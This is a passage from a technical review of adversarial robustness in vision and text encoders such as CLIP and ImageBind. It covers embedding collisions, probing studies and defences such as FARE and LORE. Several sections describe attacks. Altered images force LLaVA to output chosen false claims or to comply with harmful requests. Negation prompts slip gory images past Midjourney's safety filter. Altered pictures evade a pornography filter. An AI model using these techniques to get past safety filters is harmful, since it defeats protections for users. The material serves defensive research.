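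Embedding matching can still work because it computes a new gradient at every step, which lets it follow a curved path. A single jump based on the Jacobian is much less reliable. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested DeepFool, an attack that uses the linear approximation to estimate where a classifier's decision boundary is and jumps there. If the approximation were exact, the first jump would always change the label, but it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of photographs, depending on the classifier.

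### From flat directions to equivalence classes

Every altered picture in these experiments stays close to its original, so the experiments directly show oversensitivity. An altered cat photograph and the dog photograph it matches also form a near-collision, which is excessive invariance when measured from the dog photograph. But a match between two separate points doesn't show how the images between them are embedded, so the claim of large flat regions rests on the null space.

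Salman and colleagues derive the flatness from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs is exactly linear within each region of inputs that switch the same ReLUs on. But transformers also contain softmax functions, which are not piecewise linear, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their linear model approximate. The regions would therefore not be exactly flat even in an encoder that uses ReLU, and many transformers instead use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

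Most of the local analysis also holds for a smooth network. The Jacobian still has a null space of at least 149,504 dimensions, and gradients can still be used to find images with matching embeddings. Where all 1,024 singular values are positive, the images with the same embedding form a curved surface around x, and the null space is only tangent to this surface at x. For example, the function (a, b) → a² + b² has its null direction along b at the point (1, 0), but a straight step of 0.1 in that direction changes the output from 1 to 1.01. The output stays at 1 only along the unit circle.

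A path that follows the null directions as they change may still not reach every input with the same output. The function (x, y) → x² equals 1 on the lines x = 1 and x = −1. Its null direction on both lines is the y direction, so a path that follows it from one line never reaches the other. An encoder can therefore have a huge null space at every photograph while its equivalence classes consist of many separate pieces.

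*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) states that, for any smooth network that meets its conditions, the inputs that share an output form a smooth surface, which may have several unconnected pieces. The paper uses "equivalence class" for a single piece, which is narrower than the usual meaning of all inputs with that output.

Their algorithm follows one piece. At each point, it computes JᵀJ, a matrix whose eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space. It picks one of these eigenvectors at random, takes a short step along it and computes the matrix again. The steps must be short because each one moves slightly off the surface. The researchers tested this on a four-layer vision transformer for handwritten digits and on two BERT language models, changing the embeddings of image patches or words and then converting them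 back to images or text. On eight sentences given to a hate-speech classifier, the probability of the original label stayed roughly constant, although some of the resulting sentences received a different label. These small tests cover only a model's final predictions and don't show what the pieces look like for an encoder the size of ImageBind's. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) applies the same matrix to features inside a vision transformer.

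Salman and colleagues give one example of a longer path of images, each matched in turn to the embedding of the first. Matching the whole embedding is a stricter test than following a single class's confidence, as Level Set Traversal does. The example is good evidence that images with similar embeddings can lie along a path between different pictures. But one path through a space of 150,528 dimensions cannot establish how large connected sets of such images usually are.

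### Noise around the altered pictures

In the larger Imagenette study, Salman and colleagues also added random noise to original and altered pictures to see when ImageBind's label changed. The original pictures they tested kept the correct label up to a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.3. ImageBind labeled one altered parachute picture a tench, a kind of fish, and still did so at a noise level of 0.02. At 0.03, it labeled most of the noisy versions parachutes again.

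In random directions, the region with the wrong label around an altered picture reached only about a tenth as far as the region with the correct label around an original. An altered picture therefore seems to lie in a small pocket rather than a large flat region. However, the test measured labels instead of embeddings, and random noise seldom points along a narrow surface, so long, thin connections to other pictures could still exist.

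The researchers explain the effect of noise with the same linear approximation. If t₁ and t₂ are the embeddings of two class names and the noise level is σ, the difference between their scores should vary around its original value with variance

σ² ‖Jᵀ(t₁ − t₂)‖²

The formula correctly implies that more noise causes more errors. But a noise level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 76 steps on the 8-bit scale. That is hundreds of times beyond the range in which Szymkowiak and colleagues found the approximation accurate, so whether the labels stay stable at this level depends on how the encoder behaves much further from the photograph than that range.

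The difference between original and altered pictures can also be used to detect tampering. The user adds noise to a picture and treats it as altered if its label changes. On Imagenette, this was 100% accurate at the tested noise levels from 0.04 to 0.3, but only 64% accurate at 0.03 and 81% at 0.7. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to match the target embedding under noise as well, which would be a harder test of the detector.

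### Exact null spaces in the first layer

Some vision transformers have a null space that does not depend on the image. Their first layer cuts the image into patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by the same matrix. If a patch has more pixel values than the layer outputs for it, the matrix maps some pixel patterns to zero. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the size of this null space for several standard models.

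| Model and patch size | Pixel values per patch | Numbers after the first layer | Null-space dimensions per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-Base, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-Base, 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-Large, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-Large, 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

Apart from rounding errors, adding such a pattern at any strength doesn't change this linear layer's output, so the original and altered images collide exactly. The same pattern works on every image, as long as the pixel values stay within the allowed range. Liu and colleagues show an image covered in visible noise of this kind that gets the same prediction as the clean image.

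This null space gives the flat region that the Jacobian analysis suggested but could not establish, though only in models with large enough patches. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels, as in ImageBind's encoder, has 588 values. The encoder is larger than ViT-Large, so its first layer probably has no null space of this kind.

The later layers are not linear, so Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a single noise pattern that had little effect on the model's output when added to the first layer's output for many different images. An extra term in the loss rewarded larger noise, since a pattern of zeros would otherwise be a perfect solution. Shuffling the numbers in the finished pattern kept its overall strength the same but made the predictions much worse, so the model's tolerance depends on the direction of the noise and not just its size.

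Training a model further with such patterns made it more robust to small attacks. ViT-Small's accuracy under a one-step gradient attack rose from 13.8% to 26.0%, and its accuracy on clean pictures from 74.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 39.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 70.5%.

### Representations, classifiers and the search for a cause

Salman and colleagues say that the subject of *Intriguing Equivalence Structures* is the representation, in reply to the objection that the paper presents ordinary adversarial examples under a new name. Their procedure does not exploit any particular classifier, and they used ImageBind's classification only to check the results.

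The reply is right about the method, though Sabour and colleagues had already matched features without a class label in 2016. The work's sensitivity measurements are newer, and they help explain why such small changes are enough.

Salman and colleagues suggest, as a "plausible root cause", that transformers can give similar embeddings to inputs that are not aligned. They propose adding components that are sensitive to alignment, but do not test this. A cause specific to transformers could explain only part of the problem, since earlier experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Jacobsen and colleagues showed similar failures in convolutional networks. Szymkowiak and colleagues also found strong leading directions and short linear ranges in both kinds of network.

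They found that training strongly affects how quickly the linear approximation fails. In a vision transformer with random weights, it typically held up to 6.9 steps on the 8-bit scale, compared with 0.16 steps for the trained version. Adversarial training can make an encoder much less sensitive without making it more linear. In a ResNet-50 trained this way with limits on the Euclidean size of the change, the predicted movement in random directions fell by a factor of up to about 40, but the approximation still failed at around 0.2 steps.

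Chung and Kim (2026) point out in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* that common training losses control how the embeddings of different images are arranged, for instance by pulling matching pairs together, but do not directly control how each embedding responds to changes in its image. Across 26 encoders, they measured the Jacobian's effective rank, which estimates how many directions share this sensitivity. It was 20.8 for one version of CLIP and 28.8 for Barlow Twins, a network trained to keep the numbers in its embeddings from duplicating each other. They computed the rank from only the leading singular values, which partly explains the low numbers.

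Encoders with a higher effective rank were better at matching pictures that had the same shapes in the same positions but different colours (a correlation of 0.69). Measures of how evenly the embeddings were spread had almost no correlation with this ability. CLIP did poorly on the task, and it scored 50%, the same as guessing, on a simpler test of whether two pictures had the same arrangement of shapes.

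## 2024 to 2026: Ordinary images and sentences that encoders fail to separate

An attacker needed access to an encoder to make the altered pictures described so far. But near-collisions also occur by accident, as with the screenshots of business software, and researchers have found others among ordinary photographs and sentences.

### CLIP-blind pairs

High CLIP similarity alone does not show that CLIP has missed a difference, since the two images may really be alike. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, therefore compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called these CLIP-blind pairs. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) used 0.9 and 0.55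 with the same method.

The researchers then looked for the visible difference in each of 150 pairs and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Models answer the question separately for each picture, so the benchmark, MMVP, has 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct, so guessing between two options gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

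GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine kinds of detail: which way something faces, whether a particular feature is present, the state of an object, the number of objects, their relative positions, their colour, their physical structure, text and the camera's viewpoint. The team then tested ten CLIP-type models directly on matching two images with two short descriptions. Average scores ranged from 19.3% to 39.3%. Larger models and more training data helped only with colour and the state of objects. Each kind of detail had just 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score for that kind by 6.7 points.

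LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that vision-language models inherit the encoder's weaknesses. However, the correlations are based on only nine kinds of detail, some of which may be hard for any system.

MMVP consists of image pairs that CLIP scores as similar, so it does not show how often models make such mistakes on ordinary pictures. The scores also depend on the test format. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, turned the questions into captions and asked each model whether a picture matched the caption, using the probability of "yes" as the score. In this format, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% of the pairs right. LLaMA-3-V-8B, which uses the same image encoder with a newer language model, got 50.0%.

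### Sentence pairs and the wrong pictures they produce

The search for CLIP-blind pairs adapted a method developed for text. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) introduced that method, a system called MultiMon, in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They compared every pair of sentences in two large collections. Among the pairs with a similarity below 0.7 in a separate language encoder, they kept the 150 with the highest cosine similarity in CLIP's text encoder. GPT-4 then looked for patterns in these pairs and wrote new pairs that followed each pattern.

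GPT-4 found 14 patterns in the collected examples, including negation, numbers, spatial relations and words such as "few" and "many". For 12 of these patterns, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. Without the examples, GPT-4 named only two of the 14, so it was not simply repeating known weaknesses from its training data.

If the embeddings of "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion" are too close for a video generator to distinguish, it makes the same kind of video for both prompts, and one of the videos must be wrong. Footage of wind turbines usually shows them turning, so the error is more likely to affect "at rest". When the researchers gave "a wind turbine at rest" to VideoFusion, an open text-to-video system, it generated a video of a spinning turbine.

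To measure how often this happens with still images, two of the researchers labelled pictures from four image generators without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% of pairs from a version that started from random sentences. Among pairs with a similarity of around 0.88, the share was 65%, so the team chose that value as the threshold.

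Near-collisions in CLIP cannot be the only cause of these errors. About 70% of the prompts tested also produced wrong pictures in DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder, and in DALL-E 3, whose encoder is not public. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, but it receives a vector for each token, so two sentences with similar summary vectors may give it different inputs. The generators may also have trouble drawing an exact number of objects even when the text representation is clear.

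People can exploit such failures without computing a gradient. In less than ten minutes, Tong and colleagues wrote many harmless-sounding prompts that passed the safety filter of the image generator Midjourney but produced gory pictures. The prompts used negation and references to different times.

### Word order and negation

Swapping two words can change what a sentence describes without changing which words it contains. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of two objects. For each scene, CLIP chose between two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". It chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of scenes, where guessing gives 50%. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, it scored 62% when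 the wrong caption had swapped words.

Contrastive training gives little reason to do better, because a batch of random captions seldom contains the same words in a different arrangement.

Negation causes an even larger failure. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave CLIP photographs with four possible descriptions each, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one standard photo collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer said what was in the picture, but only 3% when it said what was absent.

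A score of 3% means the model consistently prefers a wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct description is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". If the word "not" has little effect on the text embedding, the sentence that mentions a dog is closer to the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-type models often chose descriptions that deny the presence of a visible object. They also report that these models treat "a dog" and "no dog" as nearly indistinguishable.

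Increasing the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help, but further training on millions of captions with negation raised multiple-choice accuracy by 28% according to the paper's abstract, or 40% according to its introduction. Vision-language models with a full language model also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that performance falls and then rises as models grow.

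### A similarity test with scores below chance

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can tell a change in a room from a change in camera position. Each of its 1,000 questions has four rendered pictures of an indoor scene from different viewpoints. Three show the same scene. For the other, the researchers moved, rotated, swapped, deleted or otherwise changed something in the scene before rendering it. The model has to find the picture of the changed scene.

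For each of the seventeen image encoders tested, the chosen answer was the picture with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three. The nine CLIP encoders scored between 19.0% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four pictures. Random guesses on 1,000 questions would score within about 2.7 points of 25% in 95% of attempts, so even the best CLIP score is unlikely to be due to chance.

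The low scores come from how the researchers chose the viewpoints. Many questions include a picture of the unchanged room that looks different because furniture blocks the view or another part of the room is visible. In one example, a basketball is missing from two pictures, but only one of them shows the place where the ball should be and so contradicts the others. The similarity rule tends to pick the picture that looks most different, which is often one of the unchanged room.

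A below-chance score shows that the similarities contain information, but that the rule uses it the wrong way round. When two objects had swapped places, the CLIP encoders picked the changed picture only 5.0% to 9.9% of the time. Each of the other three pictures was the changed one about 30% to 32% of the time on average, so picking one of those at random would beat guessing among all four. The scores therefore do not show that the changed and unchanged scenes have nearly the same embedding. DINOv2, the reference for visual differences in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, also scored below chance, at 16.9% to 18.6%.

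People scored 83.3%. GPT-6 Astra Pro was the best of six vision-language models at 39.7%, or 34.9% when a correct answer also needed a valid explanation. The other five scored between 14.3% and 24.2%. In an earlier test on 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the misleading picture with a clear frontal view of the original scene, and GPT-6 Astra Pro then found every deletion and swap. Its errors on the harder version therefore came from relating different viewpoints.

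### Three explanations for the missing detail

These failures have at least three possible causes. The detail may be absent from the embedding, it may be present but have little effect on cosine similarity, or it may reach a language model that does not use it. If the embedding lacks the detail, developers have to change the encoder. Otherwise, they may only need a better way to compare embeddings or a better-trained language model.

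Cosine similarity can hide a detail when embeddings share one large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, above the threshold for CLIP-blind pairs, but the sign of the second number separates them. Researchers test for such details with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one property from the embeddings while the encoder stays fixed.

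Koishigarina and colleagues trained a probe for each object to predict its colour or other attribute. On scenes of simple coloured shapes, the probes were correct for 96% of new images and all new texts, compared with about 12% for guessing among eight colours. The test scenes used object and colour combinations that were absent from training. CLIP's embeddings therefore contained information about which attribute belonged to which object, although its caption matching had not used it.

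As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so high probe accuracy for text is weaker evidence than it appears, though CLIP's accuracy was clearly higher. Accuracy for images also fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

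The team then changed only how CLIP compares the two embeddings. For an image embedding x and a text embedding t, the usual score is x·t, and the new score is x·(At), where A is a single trained matrix. For the simple scenes, training a matrix with 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries raised caption accuracy from 58% to 95%. The same method raised the SugarCrepe score for swapped words from 62% to 74%. Since A multiplies only the text embedding and contains nothing about a particular image, the image embedding must already have included the relevant detail. The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

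In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give more general evidence that a single vector contains much of a scene. They trained a small retrieval model to find words that fit an image embedding, then used language models to turn the words into descriptions of the objects and their relations. But a language model can guess plausible relations from the objects alone, so this is weaker evidence than a probe for one specific detail.

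### Summary vectors and patch embeddings

*Eyes Wide Shut?* measures the similarity between CLIP's summary vectors, whereas models such as LLaVA use the patch embeddings. Li and colleagues tested this difference with pairs of photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another. All the systems in the table use the same fixed CLIP image encoder. A pair counts as correct only if the system matches both photographs to their correct captions.

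| System | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP with more training on LLaVA's data | 1.9% |
| CLIP with patch embeddings and their positions | 22.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with patch embeddings | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with only the summary vector | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 converted to an encoder, question in the prompt | 95.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 converted to an encoder, no question | 0.0% |
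| Guessing | 25.0% |

Near-collisions would produce a score like CLIP's 1.9%. If both photographs have nearly the same embedding, CLIP usually picks the same caption for both, so it gets one right and the other wrong. CLIP was correct for 49.0% of the individual photographs, close to the half expected in that case.

LLaVA-1.5's score shows that the encoder's patch embeddings distinguish left from right. The two retrained versions suggest that the summary vector loses this information or stores it in a form that is hard to use. The results for colours are consistent with this, because an encoder can keep one kind of detail in its summary vector and lose another.

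The converted versions show that cosine similarity can work for this task. They turn a picture and a prompt into one vector and compare it with the captions by cosine. When the prompt contained the question, the vector included the relevant detail. Without the question, the system had to summarise the picture with no indication of which detail would matter, and it got none of the pairs right.

### Information that the language model does not use

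Probes have also recovered visual details from vision-language models that answer questions about those details incorrectly. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B judged the slant of textured surfaces poorly, but probes on its averaged image features explained 83% of the variation in physical slant and identified the direction of a surface's curvature 96% of the time. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that probes could accurately tell which of two objects was closer. Replacing the image sharply reduced the probes' accuracy, so they were not relying only on typical positions or on which objects usually stand in front.

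Successful probes do not show where the model goes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, traced the information through the language model in two-image tasks. The first image has one marked point or shape, and the model has to pick its match from four candidates in the second, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

When the match was an exact copy of an unfamiliar shape, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer reached 64%. Correcting for the model's preference for particular answer letters did not close the gap. Strengthening the signal that the probe used changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The model had compared the shapes, and the result was present at the answer position, but that result had almost no influence on the answer.

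The model failed at an earlier stage when matching the same part of two different objects, such as the ears of two cats. It scored 43.8%, and the probe at the answer position scored 43.3%. Probes on the image regions were about 16 points more accurate, so the language model had the information there but did not carry it to the answer.

Zhang then trained small changes to 32 attention heads, the components the model uses to relate the second image to the first. This affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters and raised accuracy on the object parts from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing these particular heads. The results show that with more training, the language model can make much better use of the same image features.

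Cao and colleagues found the same on their room scenes. They trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leaving the image encoder and connector unchanged. On 201 questions about new rooms, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 41.8%. Always giving the most common answer letter would have scored 29.4%, so learning to favor that letter cannot explain the whole improvement.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, restricted how parts of an image representation could exchange information in three models that use CLIP, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. This ability also matters for deliberately altered images. However, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that a model can fail to recognise a concept that its image encoder and language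 model both represent, if the concept is missing from the paired images and texts used to connect them.

### How researchers could show that a detail is absent

*Eyes Wide Shut?* reports, as evidence that CLIP's encoder loses some details, that combining CLIP's patch embeddings with DINOv2's raised the original LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%. LLaVA-1.5's score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%. Li and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5 by about as much without a second encoder, by changing how it generates answers so that the image had more influence. Extra features can therefore help because they are easier to use, even if the original features contain the same details.

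Probe results also depend on which property is probed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that probes on averaged features could estimate an object's volume fairly well, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.73. Training an encoder to estimate depth improved the volume estimates but did not help probes recover the object's exact composition. Averaging discards the positions of the patches, so a probe on the full grid of patches might still have recovered the composition.

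A failed probe does not prove that a detail is gone, because a more complex classifier or one with more training data might find it. The strongest evidence is an exact collision, like those that Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed for vision-language models. For most of the natural pairs in MMVP, nobody has shown that the complete grids of patch embeddings are identical.

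## 2024 to 2026: Training encoders to resist embedding attacks

Developers can also change the encoder itself through adversarial fine-tuning. This means briefly applying adversarial training, the usual defence for image classifiers, to a finished encoder, which takes far less computation than training a new one. In 2023, Mao and colleagues used it on CLIP's image encoder in a method called TeCoA. They altered ImageNet photographs so that CLIP mislabelled them, then adjusted the encoder until the altered photographs again matched the text for the correct label.

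Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found two problems with TeCoA. It compares images only with the names of ImageNet's categories, so the image embeddings can shift in ways that disrupt their match with other texts. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, although many vision-language models use image embeddings without normalizing their length.

### The FARE loss

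The alternative that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts. Let φ₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ the copy being trained. For a photograph x and a budget ε, the loss is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over images z with |z_p − x_p| ≤ ε for every pixel value p

Each training step first uses ten gradient steps to search for the allowed image z whose new embedding is furthest from the photograph's original embedding. This is the reverse of embedding matching, which moves towards a target vector. The training step then adjusts the weights of φ to reduce the distance between the two embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet for two passes, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

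The unaltered photograph is one of the allowed images, so if the loss is small, φ(x) must be close to φ₀(x). A language model trained on the old embeddings therefore receives nearly the same input as before, and developers can swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else.

A theorem in the paper gives the corresponding guarantee for comparisons with text. For any text embedding t,

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / M

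where M is the length of the longer of the two image embeddings. Suppose that M is 10 and that "cat" leads "dog" by 0.30 to 0.25. The theorem guarantees that "cat" stays ahead if neither cosine changes by more than 0.025, which requires the embedding to move by less than 0.125, or about 1% of its length. Larger movements may be harmless too, but the theorem doesn't rule out a change of label. It also covers only the vector that CLIP compares with text, whereas LLaVA uses the patch embeddings, so the evidence that LLaVA still works comes from experiments.

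In those 2024 experiments, FARE made LLaVA-1.5 much more robust to attacks but noticeably worse at captioning unaltered images. With the original encoder, the model's captions of MS-COCO photographs scored 115.5 on a scale that measures agreement with captions written by people. An attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced this to 3.1. With a FARE encoder trained for the same budget, the scores were 102.4 without an attack and 40.9 under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as a false claim about vaccines, using 25 pictures for each sentence. All 150 attempts worked on the original encoder and none worked on the FARE encoder, even though each attack ran for 10,000 steps.

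FARE also helped against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. Attacks with a budget of 16/255 raised these counts to 24 and 15, and attacks with a budget of 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because stronger attacks may exist.

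### Later methods for image encoders

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaced FARE's distance with cosine similarity. The encoder being trained processes both the clean and the attacked image, and training raises the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would maximize this similarity but be useless. To avoid this collapse, Sim-CLIP holds one embedding fixed while it adjusts the other, then swaps their roles. The loss doesn't use the original encoder, but LLaVA worked with the new encoder without retraining.

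At a budget of 4/255, LLaVA's caption score under attack was 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. The FARE score is about twice the 40.9 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Sim-CLIP's advantage was much smaller in classification, where accuracy under attack averaged 24.4% for Sim-CLIP and 24.0% for FARE over six image collections.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, dealt with the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. They found that this accuracy fell sharply early in FARE training, especially with large budgets, and that the encoder did not fully recover. LORE keeps FARE's loss and adds a limit on how far the embedding of an unaltered photograph may move:

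‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖φ₀(x)‖²

A second, very small network sets the penalty for breaking this limit separately for each picture, and training raises the penalty where the limit is exceeded. A larger ρ allows more robustness but less fidelity to the original. The limit guarantees that no cosine changes by more than 2√ρ, but at ρ = 0.1, a value used in one of the experiments, that is 0.63, far too much to protect individual labels. The evidence for LORE is therefore its measured accuracy, which was higher than FARE's with and without an attack. For DINOv2 trained with a budget of 8/255, LORE's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 80.5%, compared with 69.4% for FARE.

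The texts used to create the training attacks are another weakness. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, altered animal photographs to lower their cosine similarity to "A photo of a …" and the animal's name. Every attack lowered that similarity, but only 64.8% also lowered the picture's similarity to longer descriptions, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". Their method, SAFT, therefore trains against attacks that lower the average similarity to five descriptions of each category. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter keeps those closest to the category's name in CLIP's text encoder.

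SAFT's perturbation budget was only 1/255. SAFT led TGA-ZSR, the earlier method it builds on, by 3.9 percentage points under a standard gradient attack but by 1.2 points under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

### Text encoders

All these methods leave CLIP's text encoder as vulnerable as before. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted FARE's loss to text in a method called LEAF. Each attack it trains against can insert, delete or replace one character. LEAF searches for this change without gradients. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves it furthest.

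Changing one character can change what a sentence means, as when "cat" becomes "car". Training the encoder to ignore such a change would make it excessively invariant, the same trade-off that appeared in robust digit classifiers. LEAF therefore rejects any edit that creates a new English word. Without this rule, CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5% because the category texts worked less well, while with the rule it fell much less.

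The table compares each method with a baseline from the same paper. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are smaller and larger versions of CLIP's image encoder. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy without an attack, then with an attack at the training budget. For SAFT, that attack is AutoAttack. In these tests, the attacker could use the trained encoder itself to prepare the attack.

| Method | Test | Budget | Result | Baseline |
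|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE (2024) | ViT-L/14, 13 image collections | 4/255 | 61.1%, 32.4% | Original CLIP: 73.1%, 0.0% |
| LORE (2025) | ViT-B/32, 13 image collections | 4/255 | 50.2%, 22.5% | FARE: 44.7%, 18.2% |
| LEAF (2025) | Topics of news texts | 1 character | 73.9%, 60.1% | Original CLIP: 74.4%, 44.7% |
| SAFT (2026) | ViT-B/32, 15 image collections | 1/255 | 55.3%, 30.1% | TGA-ZSR: 54.6%, 28.9% |

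The baselines also depend on the training data. Under attacks of size 1/255, FARE's accuracy was 35.6% in the LORE paper, where it was trained on ImageNet, but 17.9% in the SAFT paper, where it was trained on a much smaller subset. The two papers also used different test datasets, but a gap this large suggests that FARE needs more varied training photographs.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined a robust image encoder with a robust text encoder and kept most of the robustness of both, but they did not test attacks that alter the image and the text together.

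### A direct test of embedding matching

Most of these tests measure whether an attack changes a label or a caption. In 2024, Salman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much adversarial training would hinder embedding matching itself. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They built a filter for pornographic images that gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in a stored collection. The attacker knew the encoder but not the collection, and altered unsafe pictures to bring their embeddings close to those of 16 safe ones.

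Fine-tuning makes embedding matching much harder but does not stop it. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the filter recognised 91.6% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 4.2% after it. With a FARE encoder, it recognised 92.2% before and 75.0% after. The attacker's budget was 8/255, twice the one used in training. The attack worked better in the other direction, when it matched safe pictures to unsafe ones. The filter's accuracy on safe pictures fell from 88.6% to 50.6%, and it labelled 34.2% of them unsafe.

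### Adding noise to the input

Other defences leave the encoder unchanged. Salman and colleagues built one for ImageBind that adds random noise to a picture and reports tampering if the label changes. *Unaligning Everything* recommends this check but does not test it against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might have to alter the picture more for the attack to survive the noise, but the published detection rates do not show how much more.

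Randomised smoothing uses noise to obtain a guarantee. For a classifier, the system labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. For an encoder, it can return the average embedding of the copies. If every embedding has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then altering the picture by a straight-line distance D moves the exact average by at most

√(2/π) × D / σ, or about 0.8 D / σ

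This holds against any attacker, including one who knows about the smoothing. In practice, the system estimates the average from a limited number of copies, so a small chance of error remains.

The guarantee is weak for the usual budgets. Two averages of vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is only informative when it is below 2. With σ = 0.25, already strong noise at about 64 steps on the 8-bit scale, this requires D to be less than 0.63. Changing all 150,528 values by a single step gives a distance of 1.5. More noise would extend the guarantee but hide more of the picture. Khodabandeh and colleagues also point to the computation that such alternatives to adversarial training require. FARE and the later methods in the table do not use smoothing, and their papers report no tests of smoothed embeddings.

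### Less sensitivity or smaller equivalence classes?

A bound on how fast embeddings change with the image does not stop an encoder from giving different images the same embedding, since an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy any such bound. FARE's loss is stricter because it also requires the new embeddings to resemble the original ones, which differ from image to image.

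The toy encoder from the first section, (10 x1, x2), reacts strongly to a faint texture, x1, and ignores the colour of a traffic light, x3. The inputs A = (0, 0, 0) and B = (0.1, 0, 5) have different colours, but their embeddings, (0, 0) and (1, 0), differ only because of the texture. Suppose that FARE trains the encoder on A and B against attacks that can change each input value by up to 0.1.

If the new encoder can only change the factor of 10, the best value is zero. This prevents an attacker from using the texture, but it also creates a harmful collision, because A and B now have exactly the same embedding.

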